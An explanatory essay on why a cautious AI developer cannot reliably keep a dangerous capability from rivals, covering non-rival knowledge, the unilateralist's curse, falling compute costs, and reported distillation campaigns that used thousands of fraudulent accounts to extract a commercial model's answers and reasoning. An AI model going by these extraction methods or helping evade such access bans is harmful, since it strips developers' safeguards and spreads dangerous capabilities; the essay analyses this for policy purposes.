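# How imitation and independent development limit a cautious AI developer's power to prevent unsafe releases by others

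## What stops a careful developer from keeping a dangerous capability to itself?

AI companies build their most capable systems by training very large neural networks, which takes specialised chips, a lot of data and staff who know how to do it. The developer with the most capable system at any given time is the leader, and the others are followers. The frontier is the highest level of capability any developer has reached.

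Some frontier capabilities are both useful and dangerous. A model that finds software flaws can help engineers fix them, but it can also help criminals exploit them. A leading developer worried about this can test its model for longer, limit access to customers it has checked, or keep the model on its own servers and sell nothing. Other developers don't have to take the same precautions. One of them may later gain the same capability and make an unsafe release, which means making a system available without adequate safeguards against the harm it could do. That harm can reach people who have never dealt with either company.

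So the leader's influence over the outcome depends on how long it can keep the capability from others, which depends on what kind of thing a capability is.

### What others can copy

Economists worked out much of the answer before anyone applied it to AI. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) distinguishes two properties of goods. A good is rival if one party's use of it prevents another's, as with a parking space. It is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, which depends on the technology and the law. A design for a new product is non-rival because any number of factories can use it at once, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it. A skill such as addition is rival, because training a second person costs as much as training the first. Romer described technology as non-rival and partially excludable, meaning that its owner can limit others'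 use enough to make research profitable, but cannot prevent it completely.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why the owner of information has only partial control over it. Any buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost, and using it in production reveals at least some of it. Employees take it with them when they change firms. Property law gives patchy protection because nobody can say exactly where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. Arrow worried that inventors who cannot capture the value of their work will do too little of it, but he considered the free spread of existing information a gain. A dangerous capability can spread in the same ways, but in that case the spread is a harm.

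An AI capability has several ingredients, which spread to other developers at very different rates. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) says that computing infrastructure and specialised talent are rival and excludable, while the knowledge that research produces is much less so.

Chips are the easiest ingredient to withhold because they are physical objects and governments can restrict their export. But that control is weakening. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists smuggling, legal sales, fast-growing stocks of chips in smaller countries, and published research on training a model across machines in different places. Most AI chips are still in American data centres, and according to the paper, nobody knows how much spread would be too much.

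A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a file of them contains the finished capability. The file is perfectly non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that weights can move instantly from one holder to another. It also calls AI development fundamentally unverifiable, a much bigger claim that it doesn't support with any measurements. Anyone who steals the file still needs chips to run it. Developers exclude others from using the weights by keeping their computers secure and choosing not to publish the file.

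Protecting training methods and data depends on secrecy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes keeping both from spreading, along with export controls on chips and tighter security for weights. Secrecy about methods is the weakest of these protections, because one researcher may be able to remember an entire method.

A researcher's skill is rival by Romer's test, because she cannot work for two companies at once. But no company owns her, and she can teach it to others. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that experts can make access controls largely ineffective over time by moving towards the best rewards and the largest computing facilities.

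A developer that announces or sells a capability also reveals that it is possible. Arrow gave the example of a metal found to resist high heat. Another inventor who hears of it and starts testing chemically related metals is already using the discovery, and no patent office could sensibly charge him for that. Likewise, another developer that knows a capability exists no longer has to wonder whether to look for it.

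Keeping a dangerous discovery secret doesn't reliably stop others from making it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat found that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it consumed. He realized this might make a bomb possible and at first decided to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were running similar experiments.

A follower needs most of these ingredients together. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that when an actor can pursue a route's prerequisites in parallel, the slowest one determines when it finishes. One scarce ingredient can therefore delay the whole route, even when everything else has leaked. For example, a rival with the method, data and staff must still wait if it lacks the chips.

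There are three such routes:

- Imitation: a follower learns from the leader's outputs, publications, staff or files, for example by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
- Open release: some developer publishes its weights, and anyone can then download, run and modify the model.
- Independent development: a follower reaches the capability through its own research and computing power, without drawing on the leader's system.

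*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower's rate of progress as its own research plus a diffusion term, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the leader each month. If the leader keeps better secrets, the diffusion term shrinks, but the follower's own research does not slow down.

### The earliest release sets the date

If several developers could each make an unsafe release of the same capability, the world first faces the danger when the first of them does so, however careful the industry is on average. Blomquist and colleagues would class this as a "weakest link" problem. They compare such problems to disease control, because an outbreak can begin anywhere and then cross borders, just as unsafe development in one place can create risk for everybody.

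A developer that withholds a dangerous capability delays its first release only if no other developer would have released it as early. The delay lasts only until the next developer's release date.

That gap can be short even when each rival is slow. Suppose a leader holds back a capability, and four rivals each need 12 months on average to reach and release it. Assume that the rivals work independently, and that each one that has not yet released the capability has the same chance of doing so every month. The chance that a particular rival has not released it after t months is e^(−t/12). The chance that none of the four has released it is that number raised to the fourth power, or e^(−t/3), so the average wait for the first release is 3 months. The chance of a release within six months is 39% with one rival and 86% with four.

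Commey applies the same rule, adding the rates, to a single actor that has several independent ways of getting a substitute for a withheld model. Theft, distillation, purchase through an intermediary and a foreign competitor's release may each be unlikely this year while the chance of at least one happening is high.

By the same calculation, persuading one of the four rivals to abstain raises the average wait from 3 months to 4. Persuading a second raises it to 6 months, and a third to 12. Most of the added delay comes from the last rivals to abstain, so a leader that persuades only one gains little.

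The 3-month estimate rests on a simplification, that each rival's chance of succeeding in a given month stays constant. Research accumulates, so a laboratory that has worked on a problem for eleven months is usually closer to solving it than one that started yesterday. If each rival's date were instead equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 24 months, each would still take 12 months on average, but the first of four would arrive after an average of 4.8 months. If all four took almost exactly a year, so would the first. For the same average, the first rival tends to arrive later when the rivals' dates are closer together.

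A leader that withholds a capability may still achieve something even if it loses this race, because not everyone is competing. Commey argues that withholding delays only those actors who lack another route to the capability. A well-funded state agency may find a substitute in about a year, a figure from his illustrative baseline, not a measurement. An opportunist without money or skill may never find one, in which case the leader's refusal keeps the capability from him until someone else releases it.

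### The unilateralist's curse

Besides the uncertainty about dates, it is uncertain whether a developer that has the capability will release it. If ten actors each have an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the careful leader is removed from the group, the chance falls only to about 61%. To bring the chance for all ten down to 10%, each actor's chance would have to be about 1%.

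*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this 10% can arise without greed or recklessness, among actors who all want only the common good. In the paper's model, each of N agents can undertake an initiative alone, and does so if and only if it believes the initiative would benefit everyone. Nobody knows the initiative's true value, and each agent's estimate of it has an independent, unbiased random error. If the initiative is harmful, each agent has some probability p of making an error large enough to think it beneficial. The probability that at least one agent goes ahead is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, the formula that gives the 65%.

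Suppose the errors in the agents' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, which is clearly bad but within the range of an honest mistake. A lone agent goes ahead 16% of the time. If all the agents are equally careful, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

When each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the more people make estimates, the further the highest one tends to be above the truth. Bostrom and colleagues took this idea from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a classic result about voting, the pooled judgment of a large group tends towards the truth if its members are right more often than not and err independently, but members who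 act alone don't pool their judgments.

An experienced bidder corrects for the winner's curse by bidding less than her own estimate. An agent facing the unilateralist's curse can likewise ask what the initiative is probably worth, given that everyone else who could have done it has declined. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally common, each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss sharing evidence beforehand and deferring to a vote or an existing institution. All these remedies work if everyone adopts them. A leader that adopts one alone lowers only its own p, which was a small part of the problem in the ten-actor example.

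The model assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. That is false for AI releases in general, since the value of a release depends partly on the developer's safeguards. The assumption holds better if the initiative is specifically an unsafe release. The model also leaves out developers' self-interest. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition can give companies reasons to invest too little in safety even when they would prefer to be careful. These incentives raise p above what honest error alone would produce.

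Another, more basic objection is that people who act alone have often been right. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' own admission that it is not at all clear that following their principle would have improved matters in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that such successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess of unilateral action did them good.

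Neither reply settles the historical question, but the record of unilateral acts seems a poor guide to the release of model weights. Bostrom and colleagues also describe Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Published weights are like the rabbits in that nobody can call them back.

The unilateralist's curse can also prevent outcomes that require everyone to take part, because the most pessimistic member can block them alone. For example, if a promise of restraint takes effect only once every developer has signed, a single refusal stops it. The same differences of opinion that make a release likely can therefore make a universal agreement fail.

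### Where rivals are not independent

Both worked examples assume that the actors are independent, but real developers read the same research, buy from some of the same suppliers and answer to some of the same regulators. Commey says that his rule for adding rates excludes common shocks.

Shared evidence makes judgments more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns of this among people who all consult the same few AI models, and compares them with banks that use the same risk models and look diversified until they fail together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million cases if their errors are independent, but about once in 67 if the hidden scores that determine who is right have a correlation of 0.5.

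With the same correlation, the chance of at least one release among the ten actors with a 10% chance each drops from 65% to roughly 40%. With perfect correlation, it would be 10%. This drop is less comforting than it looks because the expected number of actors willing to release is still one of the ten. Correlation makes it more likely that nobody releases, but also more likely that several do because the same reassuring test result misled them all.

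Shared suppliers also link the rivals' arrival dates, since a chip shortage can delay all four at once. If their dates moved together perfectly, the average wait for the first arrival would be 12 months instead of 3.

Unlike the rest, regulators can deliberately lower every actor's probability of an unsafe release. Askell and colleagues name market forces, liability law and regulation as the usual sources of a company's incentive to make safe products, and all three can affect many developers at once. If a rule cut each of the ten actors' chance of an unsafe release from 10% to 1%, the chance of at least one would fall from 65% to just under 10%. If the rule reached only nine because the tenth was in another country, the chance would be about 18%, and the developer outside the rule would account for more than half of that.

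## How do rivals copy a model they can only query?

Rivals can also learn from each other's products. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send the model text, called a prompt, and get text back, often through an API, a channel that lets one program send requests to another. A rival that becomes a customer never sees the weights, but it can distil the model by saving the answers and training its own model on them. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the rival's model the student.

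### From answers to a trained model

A follower starts with tasks in an area where it wants to improve, such as programming. It sends them to the teacher, saves the replies, discards the bad ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest. Language models handle text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, and give a probability to every possible next token. If the student gave probability q to the token the teacher actually wrote, its penalty is −ln q, which is 0.1 when q is 90% and 4.6 when q is 1%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty, so the student changes most where it gave the teacher's token a low probability.

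Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) traces distillation to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Originally, the student model learned from the teacher model's full list of probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in his newsletter Interconnects that paying customers can't do this, because the services show them only the token the model picked. But the student's average penalty over many picks is lowest when its probabilities match the teacher's, so hiding the list slows copying without ruling it out.

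The teacher can also write new practice problems, clean training data and grade the student's attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. A simple program can grade a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large codebase still works after being converted to another programming language.

A student model learns little about solving hard problems from answers alone. If it sees only that the answer to a competition question is 204, it can memorise the number and be no better at the next question. A worked solution, which may run to thousands of tokens, shows what to try, when to check and when to abandon an approach, and much of that carries over to other problems. Distillers therefore want a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation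 for military use* identifies the chain of thought as their target.

A small number of worked solutions can improve a model considerably. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to answer 920 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. R1 got 85.4% of them right. The researchers trained a student model on all 920 answers, including more than 130 wrong ones, and found that this can beat reinforcement learning from scratch, in which a model learns by trial and error with no worked examples.

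Student models trained on larger sets of solutions do much better on hard problems. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares students trained on a small, carefully chosen set with students that DeepSeek trained on a very large one. Among models with 32 billion parameters, the small-set students scored 37% on AIME and DeepSeek's scored 83%. With 1.5 billion parameters, the scores were 7% and 40%. The two groups didn't start from identical models, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference.

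The Hindustan Times cites a study in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. DeepSeek had trained it on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. An outsider copying a competitor's model would have a harder time, because the competitor could hide the model's reasoning or close the outsider's accounts.

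### Why copying costs less than discovery

Finding the worked solutions in the first place is the expensive part. Leading developers now do much of this by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, one success takes about 10 million tokens. By the time the model is on sale, it may solve the problem on the first try, and a follower can buy the solution for the price of 10,000 tokens.

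A score also carries very little information. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning yields one number for a whole attempt, while a teacher can give feedback on every token. Alibaba reports that distilling its small Qwen3 models took about a tenth of the chip time that reinforcement learning would have taken, and gave better results. A competitor would probably save less, because Alibaba could see its own teacher's full probabilities.

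Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that distillation does well when the teacher model already exists or serves many students. A follower always has an existing teacher, because the leader paid for it.

Copying can save a rival more now that leaders have changed how they train. According to the Hindustan Times, American firms use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. They also pay mathematicians and other experts to write step-by-step solutions, Mint reports, and a rival can copy the resulting skill without hiring anyone. The leader's chips also generate the copied text, so the rival can keep its own chips for training. Lambert thinks this matters a lot to Chinese developers, since accessing a banned API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors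 and setting them up.

### The allegations

In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. In February 2026, it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Later that month, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and its terms forbid this use.

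Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A leader's head start over a rival this fast begins to shrink on the day of release.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven Chinese laboratories and gave much larger counts. The figures for five of them total about 190 million exchanges between March and July.

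| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none listed | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none listed | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none listed | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
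| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |

The seventh laboratory, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Not every exchange with Claude yields a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers Claude's replies.

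The American government has made the same accusation. A White House memo in April 2026 described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that in a joint advisory in September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because that figure leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

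China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The Communist Party's theory magazine had taken a different position within the previous two months. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, describes an August article there that defended distillation as a legitimate technique that keeps AI development open.

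But the defence has some merit, because distillation is common. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models in their research. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another (Sokhansanj 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). Sokhansanj argues that "theft" is the wrong word, since a distiller gets only the answers that the service gives its customers, and that using false identities to get around a ban is the clearer offence. He made an exception for anyone who obtained the full hidden reasoning, but in July he saw no evidence that anyone had. In its September report, Anthropic alleges that several laboratories obtained some of it.

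These numbers come from companies and agencies with an interest in the outcome, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs. Some of the accounts may also have belonged to ordinary users. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites the researcher Zilan Qian, who thinks it is probably overblown to treat every student and professor using Claude through a middleman as part of a distillation campaign. There is much less doubt that Chinese developers distil American models at all, because Chinese researchers have found this in their own studies.

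### How much of the followers' progress it explains

American and Chinese experts disagree about how much copied data improves Chinese models, and nobody has measured the effect. CNAS describes an experiment that would settle the question by training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. The experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outside analyst has the model or the data.

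Comparing finished models doesn't settle it either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because programming skill is easier to copy, or because Chinese firms put their limited resources into programming, which pays.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told the Hindustan Times that Chinese developers' lag, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. This is one expert's judgment, but even if he is right, a leader that ended all copying would gain at most about six more months over these developers.

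The advisory goes further than Khan, claiming that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese firms' strategy, according to CyberScoop. But Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese firms keep up, and that their scientists are innovative. DeepSeek, for example, invented Multi-head Latent Attention, a method that makes models more efficient to run. Anthropic, in a policy paper arguing for tighter controls, also says that China's laboratories have world-class talent and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. The Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because many people of Chinese origin work in America.

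From the February numbers, Lambert estimated that 16 million exchanges might contain 150 to 400 billion tokens. His own team had used 20 billion for the corresponding stage of training Olmo 3, an open model, so this was enough to help. But he didn't think distillation was crucial. Answers from a strong teacher sometimes make the student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, and working out how to use them is itself a research problem.

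He also thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Sokhansanj used the same figure to question the whole threat, since DeepSeek was among China's best developers and had apparently copied so little. That argument is now much weaker, because the September report attributes about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

Timing is a better reason for doubt. In a later essay, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have much influence on Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2. He says that copied answers help most when a developer enters a new field, and that much work remains after that.

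CNAS argues that competitive firms wouldn't go to this much trouble unless distillation helped them. That is fair, but it shows only that distillation is worth its price, which is low. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, may be the most informative case because it has stopped distilling. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other developers' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. The evidence is still unclear, since ByteDance had barred staff from distilling closed models since 2023.

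Overall, the evidence fits Toner's view better than the advisory's. Distillation speeds up followers that are already capable, but a company that couldn't otherwise train a strong model wouldn't get one just by collecting a stronger model's answers.

### What copying cannot do

An influential early paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), suggested that training a model on a rival's answers copies little of the rival's ability. Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters at first judged them nearly as good as ChatGPT. Tests of factual knowledge, programming and reasoning then showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had gained little ability outside the tasks covered by the copied answers.

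Students now start from much stronger models than they did then, and the copied text includes long worked solutions to problems with checkable answers, which a fluent style alone can't solve. The AIME scores above are hard to explain as imitation of style. Developers also now train their models further after copying. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning outperformed models trained with either one alone.

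Distillation gives a follower a better starting point, but the follower must still pay for its own reinforcement learning. In that stage the student model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing. As Lambert points out, another model's text can't replace those attempts.

Zhang's stated objection was that a copier can keep closing the gap but will struggle to pass the leader. AI Under Heaven takes this from a paraphrase in the Chinese outlet LatePost and mentions another reported motive, avoiding trouble with the White House. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes a similar point about laboratories short of chips. They can copy a leader's methods or train on its outputs, but they have a chance of overtaking it only if they innovate faster themselves.

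Lambert is less sure. For a time, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet outperformed the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of that lead to distillation from Opus. So a student model can outperform its teacher, at least when the same company trains both and releases them at different times.

For a leader worried about an unsafe release, though, it hardly matters whether the follower can overtake, because a follower that reaches a dangerous capability six months late can still release it. Copying a model's skills also doesn't copy its safeguards. Anthropic says that in its own research, distilled models gained dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Sokhansanj, writing two months earlier, thought nobody yet knew whether this happened and wanted a government testing centre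 to study it. That study would still be worth doing, since Anthropic has a commercial stake in the answer.

### What leaks when nobody can query the model

Rivals distill a model by training on its outputs, so they can't distill one that its developer keeps entirely to itself. Anthropic reports distillation attempts by seven laboratories against the models it sells openly, but none against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. It may have missed some attempts.

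Rivals may still learn indirectly from a withheld model. Lambert says that leading developers keep some models for internal use only, to generate training data for their products. A rival that distils such a product learns from the internal model without ever querying it. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has copied a skill, others can distil it from that developer's model.

Refusing to sell access also does not stop published ideas from spreading. Google researchers published evidence in 2022 that step-by-step reasoning improves a model's results in mathematics, logic and coding, and any developer could then use the technique. Even the news that something works can redirect a rival, as with Arrow's heat-resistant metal. According to an unnamed source in AI Under Heaven, DeepSeek's people were considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design in 2022, and the launch of ChatGPT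 convinced their chief executive to bet on language models.

Departing staff can also take training secrets to rivals. Toner says an important secret may be only a sentence or two long, and that such secrets often move between countries as well as companies.

Thieves have also taken secrets. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding copied large volumes of confidential files while working at Google, many of them about its AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers.

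The most damaging theft would be of the model's weights. Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it hard but not impossible to smuggle out. Stealing that file would save the thief months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. None of the thefts she lists included weights, so anyone holding the material from OpenAI, Google or Mercor would still have had to train a model.

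## How do rivals reach the same capability without copying?

Even if a leading developer blocked every false account and kept all its files secure, rivals would still do their own research. Since long before AI, researchers working separately have often reached the same result at about the same time. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1961) argued that this is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished when he died in 1810, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* notes that other scientists made them again without seeing his work. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of independent repeated discovery, though such a list can't show how common these cases are among discoveries in general.

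Rotblat's 1939 discovery was one of these repeats. That February, the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, asking him to consider withholding results on the same question, whether splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi's group, both at Columbia University, found the neutrons and held back their papers. Joliot-Curie's group didn't need their data, because it had found the neutrons in its own experiments, and it published in March. When it declined a second request to wait, the Columbia physicists published as well. In April the Paris group estimated that each split atom released about 3.5 neutrons, and within weeks physicists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments.

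### Why AI developers arrive together

AI developers start from much of the same published research. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes an attempt to identify the inventions that made training more efficient over the past decade or so. Two account for most of the gain. One is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The other is a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data, which Google's DeepMind laboratory published in 2022. Leading developers now keep more of their methods secret, but newcomers can still use these two.

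A rival can also learn how to improve its models from published scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power, or compute, used to train it. The rival can train a few small models, fit the curve and estimate how well a large one will perform before paying to train it. It can see that the leaders have taken this approach, since the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

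Rivals also buy many of the same chips, so a better chip lowers costs for several of them at once. Even Chinese developers, whom American export controls are meant to hold back, depend on American designs. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also reports on AI, says that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy chips, smuggle them, and rent many in data centres abroad.

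Finally, an announcement that something works tells rivals where to put their staff and chips, as with Arrow's heat-resistant metal.

Independent development still takes a lot of compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates what a follower six months behind the leader needs to avoid falling further back without copying anything. It must have the research capacity the leader had six months earlier, which is 0.71 of the leader's capacity today. The calculation assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so the follower needs half the leader's compute. Several American companies may be able to afford that. China as a whole has about a sixteenth of America's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, which by the same rule gives it only a quarter of the research capacity. National totals are a rough guide to individual companies, but they suggest that Chinese developers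 would fall further behind if they learned nothing from anyone else.

### How falling costs let more developers in

A developer that can't match the leader's spending can wait until the same capability costs less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives examples. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

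The cost of reaching a given capability falls because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly gains at about 1.3 times for chips and 3 times for algorithms. Together, these gains cut the cost by a factor of about 3.9 each year.

As the price of a given level of performance falls, more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same fall in price lets a developer with a fixed budget reach a higher level than before, which they call the performance effect.

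Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion on training a model with some dangerous capability. If costs fall threefold a year, the same capability costs $333 million after one year and about $111 million after two. If they fall sixfold a year, it costs about $28 million after two years. A company with $100 million to spend can afford it after 25 months in the slower case and 15 months in the faster one. Smaller companies follow, then research groups, and eventually perhaps individuals.

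The leader benefits from the same savings. If the cost of training a given model falls sixfold a year, the leader's next $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $6 billion a year earlier. It can stay ahead for as long as it keeps training, so it will usually be the first to reach a new capability, dangerous or not. But it may not notice the danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available.

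A leader's stronger models also offer some protection against its followers' weaker ones. For example, the leader could sell tools that detect attacks by less capable systems. But this works only where defence is feasible. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good model of proteins may not be enough to find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a somewhat weaker one.

If the leader stops training because it thinks the next model would be too dangerous, it gives up the performance effect, but the access effect continues as long as anyone keeps improving chips and algorithms. Pilz and colleagues consider a developer that correctly judges a model to be uncontrollable and refuses to deploy it. Other developers will still become able to build such a model over time, and the risk that one of them does will grow.

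The basic model in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes that every developer's budget stays constant, that all developers get the same algorithms at the same time, and that none can use other developers' models. The first two assumptions probably make followers look faster than they are, since leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their inventions secret. The paper accepts that secrecy could slow low-budget developers substantially, but finds that they still catch up in the long run if the field shares some progress. The third assumption makes followers look slower than they are, because they can use, copy or download models they could never have trained themselves.

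### How fast costs fall

Researchers disagree widely about how quickly the compute needed to reach a given performance falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that it halved every 8.4 months, or fell a little less than threefold a year. That estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that has since improved models so much.

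Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a sixfold fall each year. They first combined 38 tests of 179 models into one scale of capability, C. Then they assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where F is the compute used in training, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, the factor is about 6.

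The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only from twelve of Meta's Llama models, in three families. The Llama 2 family alone gives a yearly factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. For each capability level, the analysis finds the least compute any model had used to reach that level by each date, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across capability levels was 16-fold per year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60-fold. The post's overall forecast for the following year was a 20-fold decline, with an 80% interval from 2-fold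 to 200-fold.

MIRI's approach is simple but sensitive to individual models. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one capability level, using an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less. The gap arose because Grok 3 used more compute than necessary, not because training became that much more efficient in a week. When MIRI reran the analysis without a few such models, the results fell somewhat but stayed well above threefold.

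Much of the disagreement comes from which models each estimate includes. MIRI wanted to know how soon someone else can reach a capability by any means, so it included models trained on other models' answers, a practice called distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled. Their lower figure is therefore the better guide to a follower that copies nothing, although developers don't always disclose distillation, so some distilled models may remain in the sample. MIRI's figure is more useful to a leader worried about all its rivals.

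The gain from a new algorithm can also depend on how much compute a developer has. The Epoch AI essay describes an experiment comparing the Transformer with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as many. An estimate made at the scale of the largest models may therefore overstate how much small developers gain. But the experiment used very small models, and applying its results to real ones means extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000.

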